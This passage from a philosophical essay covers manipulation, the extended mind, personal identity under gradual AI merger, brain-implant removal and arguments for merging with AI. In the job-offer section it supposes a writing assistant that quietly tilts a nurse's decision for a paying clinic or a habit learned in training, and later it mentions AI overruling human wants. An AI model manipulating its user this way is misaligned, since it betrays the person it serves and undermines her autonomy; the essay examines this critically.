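Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to defend a much more sweeping conclusion. His target is compatibilism, the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument. In each of four cases, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons:

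1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill her. He would not have done so without it.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time. They do not intervene again.
3. Plum had an ordinary birth, but rigorous training at home and in his community gave him the same selfish habits.
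4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true, and he comes to reason in the same way.

In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed. His decision comes from his character, he approves of the desire behind it, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and control himself accordingly.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either. In Pereboom's view, the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision every time.

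Michael McKenna accepts that neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, but he reasons from case 4 back to case 1. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum of case 4 is responsible, and should at least be undecided. The same person should then also be undecided about case 1. McKenna's reply is known as hard-line because he refuses to grant that the manipulated Plum is blameless. It is logically as good as Pereboom's argument, so readers have to decide whether they are surer about case 1 or case 4. Most people are probably surer about case 1, the case with the button.

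Other compatibilists give soft-line replies, which Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes as holding that Plum is responsible in some of the cases and not in others, because he fails to meet a plausible condition in some of them. Buckareff offers one for case 1. He borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces exactly the nerve signals needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is entirely up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks the button is similar, because the route from Plum's wish to make up his mind to his decision runs through the intentions of other people, who can guarantee the result. On this view, Plum did not decide anything, because the neuroscientists settled the matter.

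Pereboom can reply that the neuroscientists are not essential. Plum would still seem blameless if a machine that had come into existence by chance had done the same thing to his brain. In a similar variant of Mele's story, an electromagnetic storm changes a gentle woman's values overnight. Case 2 raises the opposite difficulty, because the manipulators finish their work before there is a Plum whose capacities they could bypass. A soft-line reply that handles one case often fails on another, and Buckareff claims to have answered only the first case.

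Determinism may matter less than Pereboom suggests. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman whom manipulators have altered as they altered Sally, but in a world where some things happen by chance. Whether she kills one neighbour, kills his twin or faints is partly a matter of chance. She still doesn't seem responsible for the killing that follows. By the same reasoning, adding some randomness to a persuasive device would not make the resulting choice the user's own.

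Fischer suggests that when people hesitate about Plum, they are noticing that he lacks autonomy, and that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. This distinction is useful for BCIs. Bradford Smith took responsibility for the replies that Grok drafted, but that doesn't settle how far the opinions in them were his.

Even if Pereboom is right, his conclusion offers little help in choosing between devices, because it would apply equally to choices influenced by a stimulator, a chatbot or a relative. People would still want to know why the button in case 1 is so much more disturbing than an ordinary upbringing.

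### Otto's notebook

All of these theories treat the machine as something outside the person. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that this can be a mistake. Its first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, most people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

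According to the parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head.

They extend the principle to beliefs with a story about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook. Four features of the case support this:

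1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are confident about the first three but think the fourth is debatable, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

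Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics, argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A pencil does not start to think just because a mathematician is using it. Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that requiring this kind of meaning cannot settle whether an object is part of a mental process or merely makes it possible, and that the two sides have reached a stalemate.

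Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, accepts that function is what matters but denies that Otto's notebook functions like memory. Human memory reconstructs the past and checks the result as it does so, while a notebook only stores what someone wrote. This objection has less force against generative AI, which, like memory, produces each answer afresh. But an AI's answer may contain claims that its user has never seen, let alone accepted, so it is more likely than the notebook to fail the fourth condition.

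In 2025 Clark applied the idea to generative AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information, if properly integrated with what the brain knows, "counts as part of your extended mind". He expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. New Scientist reports that he also worries about what would happen to people who depend on such services if a power cut or cyberattack took those services offline.

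Other philosophers doubt that "extension" is the right word for a system that contributes new ideas. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes the term "midtended" for a process between intending and extending, in which an AI adds material while a person is still writing or drawing. Unlike Otto's notebook, which holds only what he put into it, autocomplete adds to a thought that the writer is still forming.

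### Whose aims does the device serve?

Otto uses his notebook only for his own purposes, while a commercial assistant also serves the company that makes it, and perhaps advertisers. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false address that someone had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer. The first three conditions would hold, since he would find the address easily and trust it as usual. Only the fourth would prevent the address from counting as his belief, and they are least sure about that condition.

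People do trust records that others have altered. In a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo, described by New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the original list. On Clark and Chalmers's account, a person's trust in a device makes it part of their mind, but that trust also makes the device a good way to deceive them.

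Buckareff compares two devices that might be in Plum's brain. One is a prosthetic that replaces damaged tissue and lets him make up his mind again. It has no aims and does a job that his neurons used to do, so his decisions remain his. The other carries out his intentions only when they match what its designer wants. It is not an agent either, but it carries out the designer's intentions by proxy and so undermines Plum's agency just as the designer would.

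Real products will mostly fall between the two. An assistant might help its user faithfully with a thousand messages and favour the maker's business partners in ten. It would be odd to call the assistant part of her mind except on those ten occasions. Brains are not perfectly faithful either. Evolution gave people a craving for sugar that often works against their plans, yet we still consider it part of the mind.

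A device that serves its maker's aims could therefore be part of someone's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense. But that would not make every choice it produced her own, because something can be in a person's mind without belonging to her will. Sally's new values do not seem to be hers even though they are inside her skull, while the address Otto carries in his pocket does seem to be his. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel in which a man who has unplugged himself from a computer system, but still receives information from it, wonders, "How do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

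In defending the extended mind thesis, Clark and Chalmers point out that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an assistant really is part of its user's mind, a company that secretly adjusts it is doing something closer to what the psychologists did to Sally than to ordinary advertising. The company might argue that whatever the assistant suggests is the user's own idea because the assistant is part of her, but the thesis supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

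### What counts as manipulation?

Sally's psychologists replaced almost everything she cared about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation, such as flattery, guilt trips and misleading emphasis. AI systems that people use today are capable only of the ordinary kind.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works on people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the autocomplete experiments well. It also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they don't know about. But it leaves out familiar cases of manipulation. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone isn't hiding anything, and a guilt trip may work even when its target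 knows what is going on.

There are several rival definitions:

- Trickery: in 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. This covers lies, unwarranted guilt and drawing too much attention to something unimportant. Nagging is again hard to fit in.
- Pressure: Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described influence that is stronger than persuasion and weaker than coercion, such as a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. This covers nagging but not deception, so most philosophers who use it say that manipulation has other forms too.
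- Mistake: Noggle now tries to combine trickery and pressure. In his 2025 theory, a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or a moment of weakness in which they act against their own better judgement.
- Negligence: Michael Klenk argues that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people real reasons to do what the manipulator wants.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work. He thinks whether something counts as manipulation depends on how closely it resembles clear examples, in which one person operates another like a mechanism.

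AI makes it more important how manipulation is defined. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, singles out Noggle's definition as the most significant of the definitions that depend on what the influencer is trying to do. But a system trained to get its suggestions accepted may influence people in ways that nobody intended. Negligence fits this situation best, because a company can be careless about how its product persuades people without wanting to deceive them.

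Designers sometimes answer that influence is unavoidable because an interface has to show options in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

### A job offer

The theories are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose Marta, a nurse, uses an EEG headset with a writing assistant that handles her messages. A private clinic in another city offers her a job. The assistant has learned that she agrees more readily when well rested and seldom reads past the second paragraph. It brings up the offer on a morning when she seems alert, puts the higher salary first and the longer shifts in the third paragraph, and drafts a warm acceptance. Everything it tells her is true. She thinks about it for a day, accepts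 and is pleased.

The assistant may not have changed Marta's decision. Suppose that of 100 people in her position, 40 would accept without the tilt and 60 with it. If the tilt puts nobody off, 20 of the 60 who accept do so because of it. On these figures alone, the chance that it changed Marta's decision is one in three, and she probably couldn't judge it much better. But suppose she is one of the 20.

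The tilt could have three causes. Marta may have asked for it a year ago because she turns down every opportunity and regrets doing so. The clinic may have paid the assistant's maker for it. Or nobody may have chosen it, and the assistant developed it during training because tilted drafts were accepted more often.

| Account | Marta asked for a push | The clinic paid | Nobody chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
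| Endorsement | Her own choice | Her own choice | Her own choice |
| History (Christman) | Her own choice | Not her own if she would reject her wish for the job on learning of the payment | Depends on whether she would mind |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Her own if serious bad news would have reached her | The same | The same |
| Relational | Her own, with help in keeping a resolution | Her own unless relying on the assistant has weakened her self-trust | The same |
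| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Influence is hidden, but it is unclear who manipulated her |
| Trickery | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Negligence | Not manipulation if the maker took care that she would see the drawbacks | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Endorsement cannot distinguish a push that Marta asked for from one that the clinic bought, because she is equally pleased in both cases. Most people would care a great deal about that difference. Christman's theory does distinguish them. Mele's might not, because the assistant did not change Marta's values, and she used them to think about the offer for a day. The assistant interfered with what she noticed, which is far less than the psychologists did to Sally.

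Whether Marta's choice was responsive to reasons depends on where her decision-making ends. She would have refused if she had known that the clinic had a terrible safety record, so she responds to reasons when considered alone. But the assistant might have put the safety record in the third paragraph too. If the assistant is part of the process that produced her choice, as Clark and Chalmers might say, then that process responds badly to reasons against accepting. The better integrated the assistant is, the more its failure to give those reasons proper weight counts as her own.

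If determinism is true, Pereboom would say that Marta isn't responsible in the required sense in any version, with or without the tilt. Buckareff's objection to the button doesn't apply to her. The assistant made acceptance more likely but didn't guarantee it, since 40 of the 100 people would refuse even with the tilt. Marta made a decision, and the dispute is over how autonomous it was.

Definitions of manipulation disagree most when nobody chose the tilt. Marta is in the same position as if the clinic had paid, because the same arrangement of true statements led her to the same job. Yet on the trickery account she wasn't manipulated, since nobody was trying to mislead her. That account seems to focus too much on the influencer. A definition based on intent may be right for deciding how much to blame a company, but Marta's autonomy depends on what happened to her.

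Christman's test looks the most useful for cases like Marta's, despite the doubt about who should answer it. It explains why the payment matters, and someone could apply it by telling her about the payment. The answer would depend on when they told her. On the day she accepts, Marta can still compare the clinic with her old job. A year later she has colleagues she likes and a flat nearby, and she may sincerely say that she doesn't care how the offer reached her. Like the people who came to prefer a swapped face, she might by then have preferences that the choice created.

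## Does a gradual merger change who the person is?

Marta's assistant influenced one decision. Over several years, an interface could also change what she cares about, and a slow change is harder to refuse than a sudden one. If a company offered to make her suddenly care far less about patients who cannot pay, she would say no. But she might not notice any difference after an update that made her care 2% less, and the next update would seem just as harmless.

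This has the form of a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap too. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, finds similar arguments throughout the ethics that followed the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. For Marta's values, the argument is:

1. Her present values are acceptable.
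2. If one set of values is acceptable, so is a set that differs from it very slightly.
3. Therefore any values she could reach through enough slight changes are acceptable.

At the start, Marta would reject the conclusion. She could argue that slight differences sometimes matter and set a limit on the total change. Any exact limit would be arbitrary, but speed limits are also arbitrary and still useful. She could also say it is only nearly true that slight differences never matter, because each change is a small loss and small losses add up. Someone who thinks that people make a value their own by endorsing it could accept the conclusion, since Marta will approve of her values at every stage.

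The argument also leaves out that earlier updates have already changed the Marta who judges each new one. She considers only the next step, so nobody asks the original Marta about the whole change.

### Fifty updates

Suppose Marta starts with a weight of 100 on treating patients who cannot pay, and each update lowers the current weight by 2%. After n updates, the weight is 100 × 0.98ⁿ. It falls below 50 at the 35th update and is about 36 after the 50th.

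Marta approved a 2% reduction every time. If she had compared each result with her original weight and refused to go below 90, she would have accepted five updates and rejected the sixth. The reductions also shrink in absolute terms, from 2 points for the first to about 0.7 for the last, so the process looks gentler as it goes on.

Real values do not have numerical weights, and the example assumes that every update changes the weight in the same direction. If each update were as likely to raise the weight by 2% as to lower it by 2%, most of the changes would cancel out. About two times in three, the weight would finish within 13% of where it started.

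### Education changes people too

A medical student may lose much of her idealism during training, with no machine involved. Her earlier self would have refused the change, but that does not prove that something has gone wrong. The same is true of new parents and religious converts.

How the change happens is more informative. If Marta came to care less about free treatment because she learned that it was failing patients, she could give that as her reason and change her mind again if the evidence proved false. If the updates just lowered the weight she gives it, she would have no such evidence to reconsider. Ordinary life also exposes people to teachers, friends and relatives who disagree with one another, whereas one company's updates could push in the same direction for years. But schools can indoctrinate, and an assistant could introduce Marta to good arguments she had never heard.

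According to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, many philosophers consider a sudden loss of psychological connections worse than the same loss spread over a long life, so near-instant enhancement is closer to death than slow self-improvement is. On that view, fifty small updates are better for Marta than one large one. But she would probably notice if she woke up caring roughly a third as much as she had the night before. Spreading the change out keeps her closely connected to her recent self, but it also makes it harder for her to object.

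### Would she still be Marta?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes two meanings of "the same". Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively but not numerically identical. If someone paints one of them red, it is still numerically the same ball. Similarly, a man may say that marriage will make him a different person and still expect to be numerically the same person afterwards.

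Marta's values have changed, so she is qualitatively different. Whether a merger could also make her numerically a different person is a separate question. Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines someone who keeps adding brain chips over the years and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" This leads to another sorites argument:

1. The person before the first update is Marta.
2. If the person after any number of updates is Marta, so is the person after one more.
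3. Therefore the person after the last update is Marta.

| Response | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| There is a hidden boundary, perhaps because Marta has a soul that leaves at some point | 2, because one update ends her existence, though nobody could tell which |
| It is vague who counts as Marta | 2 as a complete truth, because in the middle there is no definite answer |
| There is no lasting self | 1, because there was never a Marta of the kind the argument needs |
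| Psychological continuity makes her the same person | Neither, if each update leaves her closely connected to the person before it |
| She is a living organism | Neither, as long as the organism stays alive |

The psychological view goes back to John Locke, who thought memory makes someone the same person over time. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the story of a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The officer remembered a flogging he got as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible. Philosophers usually repair the view by counting overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, which connect the general to the boy through the officer.

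Chains of this kind make it easy to remain the same person. The fifty updates leave Marta's memories and most of her character unchanged, and she could remain the same person through much bigger changes if they came slowly enough. Turner and Schneider (2020) point out in *Could You Merge With AI?* that a device could even strengthen continuity by preserving memories that its user would otherwise have lost.

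On the narrative view, people need to make sense of their lives as a story as well as be connected to their pasts. A lifelog, which records what someone sees and arranges it into a story, might help with this. But if the software does all the arranging, the result is closer to a biography than an autobiography.

On the organism view, by contrast, Marta is a living human animal, and no change of values could replace her with someone else. In *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, Coseru (2024) defends a version in which organisms are processes, so constant change is part of what keeps them in existence. Living things generate, organise and regulate themselves, while computers depend on factories and power grids. On this account, an implant inside a living person would not threaten the person's identity, but a computer that replaced the brain might not keep anyone alive.

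Parfit (2007) objects in *Persons, bodies, and human beings* that theories based on the body don't give enough weight to the brain, which controls the rest of the body and is where consciousness occurs. Most people would expect to go wherever their brain went. Even so, the organism view gives the most natural description of Marta after the fifty updates, as one woman who has changed.

### Parfit and Greta Garbo

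Parfit thought the question might have no answer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his "combined spectrum", a range of operations that replace 1% of a person's body and mind, then 2%, and so on up to 100%. The replacement parts resemble those of the film star Greta Garbo, so the person at the far end is just like her and has nothing of the original.

Derek Parfit imagined a range of possible operations, each replacing slightly more of his body and mind than the one before. He was certain that he would survive the smallest operation and that the person left after the largest would not be him. Yet it is hard to believe that replacing one per cent more could make the difference between life and death. He concluded that in the middle cases, "Would it be me?" is an empty question, because someone who knew exactly which parts of the body and mind remained would already know everything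 about what had happened.

Parfit's combined spectrum doesn't show that a gradual merger would end anyone's life. Its cases are alternative operations, each performed all at once on the same original person, whereas each stage of a merger grows out of the one before. Parfit notes that a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are one insect, while an artist who paints over a self-portrait to make a portrait of his father has destroyed the first picture, even though the two portraits look far more alike than the caterpillar and butterfly do. A slow merger could resemble either case, depending largely on whether the later stages develop from the person's own memories and aims or merely cover them up.

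Parfit's more radical claim is that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose one person divided into two, each with the original's memories and character. They could not both be numerically identical to the original, because they are two people. But the original's relation to each of them would contain everything worth caring about, and it would be odd to regard having two such successors as death. In *The indeterminacy of identity*, Parfit (1993) calls what matters Relation R, meaning psychological continuity and connectedness.

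Because connectedness comes in degrees, Marta can ask how much of what she cares about will remain after the updates, which is a better question than whether the person afterward will be her. She can't answer it simply by counting memories and traits, because some matter more to her than others. She might happily forget most of her schooldays but be appalled to lose her concern for her patients.

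Philosophers also disagree about whether the connections need their normal cause. Parfit thought any cause would do, including a machine that destroyed his body and built an exact replica on Mars. Peter Unger held that enough of the brain must continue to exist. If Unger is right, a chip that perfectly preserved Marta's memories could still be a disaster for her if it replaced too much of her brain.

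### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

A merger that replaced the brain might also end consciousness. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that it would not, provided the replacements did the same job. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. The argument then proceeds by elimination:

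1. Suppose that the all-silicon system at the end has no experiences.
2. Then the man's experience must either vanish suddenly at some point or fade gradually.
3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. Nothing else in the known laws of nature is so abrupt.
4. If it faded, there would be a halfway stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe would see only a tepid pink but sincerely insist that the players' shirts were bright red. He would be thinking as clearly as ever and be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
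5. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the silicon system probably does have experiences.

John Searle suggested that a man whose neurons were gradually replaced with chips might realise he was going blind and try to cry out, only to hear his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the thought "I'm going blind" would need some process in the brain to support it. The remaining neurons work as they did before, and the chips do what the replaced neurons did, so there is nowhere for the new thought to occur.

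Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument, because it allows for gradual change and rejects the middle stages for a separate reason. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks vagueness still provides a way to resist the argument. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that there is no exact number of chips at which a brain stops being a brain. It would then be indefinite whether Joe had the original vivid experience or none at all, so he would not definitely have a faded experience or definitely be mistaken about what he experienced.

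This avoids the strange case of a clear-thinking man who is wrong about everything he feels. But it means there might be no fact about whether someone is feeling anything, which is harder to accept than there being no fact about whether a man is bald. Mogensen also mentions Ned Block's objection that Chalmers shouldn't assume nothing is wrong with Joe, because Joe's introspection is failing badly.

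Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion offers limited reassurance about merging. It applies to chips that do exactly what the neurons did, whereas people want to merge with AI to think differently. It also covers only whether someone would be conscious at the end, not whether they would be the same person.

### Schneider's warning

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies AI and the mind, argues in her book *Artificial You* (2019) that merging could defeat its own purpose. In an excerpt published by Nautilus, she gives two reasons. If microchips cannot support consciousness, someone who replaced the relevant parts of the brain would become a "zombie" that behaved normally but felt nothing. Even if chips can support consciousness, too many changes might produce a different person.

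Schneider proposes a chip test for the first danger. Surgeons would replace a small brain area involved in consciousness with a chip and ask the patient whether anything was missing. A reported loss would be useful evidence against that chip. Passing the test would prove much less, because a chip that exactly copied the tissue's function would lead the patient to say nothing was missing even if experience had been lost, just as Joe insists that he sees bright red.

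Her argument about identity is mainly against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information that could move from a brain to a computer. Her example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and copy it into an android body. The android wakes up believing it is Jake, but Jake himself climbs out of the scanner still dying. The two have the same pattern but are obviously not the same person, so sharing a pattern cannot be enough to make them one person.

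A patternist can reply that the person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. This rules out the android but seems to permit gradual replacement. In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) considers a patient whose doctor replaces 1% of her neurons at each visit. Replacing 1% seems harmless, but at 100% she consists of new material, like a replica. Schneider thinks it absurd that any particular percentage could mark the change, and concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

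This argument is weaker than the one about copying. A distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, like the one between a heap of sand and a few grains. The view that a person is their brain has the same problem, because it needs to explain how many neurons a surgeon could replace before it was a different brain. Parfit describes a wooden ship that sailors repair in harbour for fifty years until none of the original wood is left. Most people would call it the same ship, and they might say the same of a slowly repaired brain. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book, *Artificial You*, notes that the continuity requirement still leaves no principled line between fatal uploading and harmless minor enhancement.

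Turner and Schneider imagine a product called Merge that would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The main theories of identity disagree about whether the customer would survive, so Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". That advice is sensible for replacing a working brain, where a mistake could be fatal and go unnoticed, but it applies less strongly to a removable implant that leaves the brain in place.

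### "It became me"

Nobody has had their brain replaced neuron by neuron, so the human evidence concerns people who came to feel that an added device was part of them. The best-known case is Rita Leggett, an Australian who had epilepsy from birth. According to the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she was 49 when she became one of 15 patients in the first human trial of an implant made by the Seattle company NeuroVista.

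One woman's implant recorded activity from the surface of her brain, and a program looked for signs of a coming seizure. If it found any, a handheld device warned her so she could take medication or find somewhere safe. She told researchers "It became me" and "with this device I found myself," according to OpenMind.

NeuroVista ran out of money, and in 2013 Leggett learned that her implant would have to come out. She kept it for as long as she could. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes interviews with one participant over six years. With the implant, she felt more capable and more continuous as a person, and its removal caused lasting trauma. Years later, Leggett said in a Star-Telegram report, "It's like it's there but it's not there."

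The implant gave her information about her seizure risk but never stimulated her brain, and she changed her life around that information. A person who can trust that a seizure isn't coming can go out alone, make plans and stop thinking of herself as someone who might collapse at any moment. Her case is evidence that a device can transform how someone sees herself without directly altering her brain activity. A wearable device that gave equally good warnings might have done the same.

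It is much harder to tell whether she lost a part of herself or a treatment that worked. Removing the implant also ended the warnings, and her old uncertainty came back. Someone who lost an effective drug or a well-trained seizure-alert dog might grieve in a similar way. These explanations can't be separated using the interviews, because nobody lost the implant but kept the warnings.

One case also cannot show how common such feelings are. *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a 2017 study by Gilbert and colleagues, covers six patients from the trial, apparently including Leggett. Four felt more in control of their daily lives, but only one described fusing with the device and gaining a new identity. The researchers also found signs of self-estrangement. *Narrative Devices* (2020) argues that the study's idea of identity was too narrow, because predictions about a person's own brain can change the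 story she tells about herself even if she reports no new self.

Other implant users have had very different experiences. The Star's *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (2023) contrasts a paralysed man's delight at closing his hand by thought with a second recipient's wish to have the device removed. Gilbert, however, quotes a user with a spinal cord injury who compared removal to the trauma of the injury itself and spoke of "losing your own identity again". A 2025 review, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, found reports of confusion, anxiety and feelings of unreality after removal, but no standard way to measure disruption to a person's sense of self.

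### Is removing an implant an injury?

Marcello Ienca, who co-wrote the case report on the implant's removal, told MIT Technology Review that if a BCI can become part of a person, only medical necessity could justify removing it without that person's consent. He compared forced removal to taking an organ. If the extended mind thesis is right, the comparison could also apply to devices outside the body.

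Gilbert and colleagues also write that the company had created a new person and that removing the implant terminated that person. This can't be literally true, because Leggett remembers having the implant and misses it, which she could not do if she had begun to exist only after it came out. In Parfit's terms, she changed qualitatively twice but remained numerically the same woman. The removal was therefore less like killing someone than like a serious injury that takes away an ability.

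An operation can do this kind of harm even when it goes well medically. In the BrainGate trial, surgeons removed electrode arrays from five participants who had chosen removal after more than a year. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (2023) reports that three of these removals had no complications, and that one participant resumed her usual activities the next day. Complication counts and recovery times would not reveal a loss like Leggett's.

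Unlike an organ, an implant may depend on its manufacturer for new batteries, repairs and software. If Leggett had kept hers after NeuroVista closed, it could have broken or become infected, with no company left to help. A right to keep the hardware would have helped her little without someone to maintain it. A company could also cause much of the harm of removal without surgery, by ending a subscription or releasing an update that made the device useless.

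A duty to avoid this doesn't depend on proving that the device is part of the person. Doctors who start a treatment already have reason not to stop it abruptly once a patient relies on it. Dependence is also easier to establish than identity, because others can observe what the patient can no longer do without the device. An appeal to identity would strengthen the case mainly when a replacement worked equally well. If Leggett had received another device with equally accurate warnings and still felt that she had lost a part of herself, dependence alone could not explain the loss.

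A volunteer may agree before surgery to give an implant back when the trial ends, then come to feel that she cannot live without it. The company can cite her earlier agreement, just as the original Marta's refusal counts against the approval she gives later. But Marta's refusal would protect her from someone else's influence, whereas the volunteer's agreement would permit an operation she now refuses. Patients can normally withdraw consent to surgery until it begins, and signing a trial form years earlier should not take that right away. Accounts of Leggett's case differ over whether she consented to the removal or it was done against her will. Both could be true if her only alternative was an implant that nobody would maintain.

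## Would merging with AI preserve human influence over society?

Rita Leggett wanted to keep an implant that helped her live with epilepsy, whereas the best-known advocates of merging want healthy people to join with AI so that humans keep some control over the future.

In Wait But Why's 2017 article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Elon Musk explained why he wanted people to merge with AI. He expected AI to far surpass human abilities and thought that people who did not merge with it would be left behind, "like a house cat". He also thought an AI was more likely to turn on people if it remained separate from them. With a close enough connection, he said, "the AI wouldn't be 'other'", because it would be part of the person. He imagined billions of people, each joined to an AI, deciding about the future together.

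In *The Merge*, a blog post from the same year, Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate, so he wanted humans and AI to be on one team. The merger would not require electrodes, since people might instead become "really close friends with a chatbot". He believed it had already begun, but his examples of phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that he found hard to resist sound more like people losing control than keeping it.

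More recent advocates emphasise convenience as well as survival. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because he thinks external devices slow people's access to AI, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI said it invested in Merge Labs because technology becomes more useful when people can express their intent more directly. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) expects AI to become "a natural, joyful extension of you". She now works at Conduit, a start-up that is training models to turn brain recordings into text without surgery. In *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy wants to speed up BCIs as an answer to superintelligent AI.

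The argument that most of them share, at least in part, goes like this:

1. People who cannot keep pace with AI will lose influence over society.
2. A closer connection with AI would let people keep pace.
3. Therefore a closer connection would preserve their influence.

Altman's separate point about conflict is less convincing, because connecting two things does not give them the same aims. Even within one brain, a person can want to quit smoking and still crave cigarettes. Musk compared the future relationship between AI and the cortex to the present one between the cortex and the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and appetite. Human thought would then play the part that hunger plays now. It would supply wants, and the AI would work out what to do about them. This might leave humans with a lot of influence, since people spend much of their lives satisfying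 their appetites, but people also learn to overrule their appetites, and an AI might learn to overrule human wants in the same way.

### Is the connection too slow?

Musk's case for merging depends on bandwidth, the rate at which a person and a machine can exchange information. He complained that phone users communicate by "moving two thumbs very slowly", and he thought AI would act independently if people were too slow to communicate with.

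*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. The paper's estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects.

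Typists might be limited by their fingers rather than their brains, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. These competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, which suggests that their brains are not much faster than their hands.

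Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The implants in the studies they cite were slower. One decoded handwriting at 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the formula they use for typing. Newer devices may be faster, and any of these speeds could transform the life of someone who cannot speak. But for a healthy person who types 40 words a minute with her thumbs, an interface that worked at a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute would be four times as fast, and she could get the same gain by talking to her phone.

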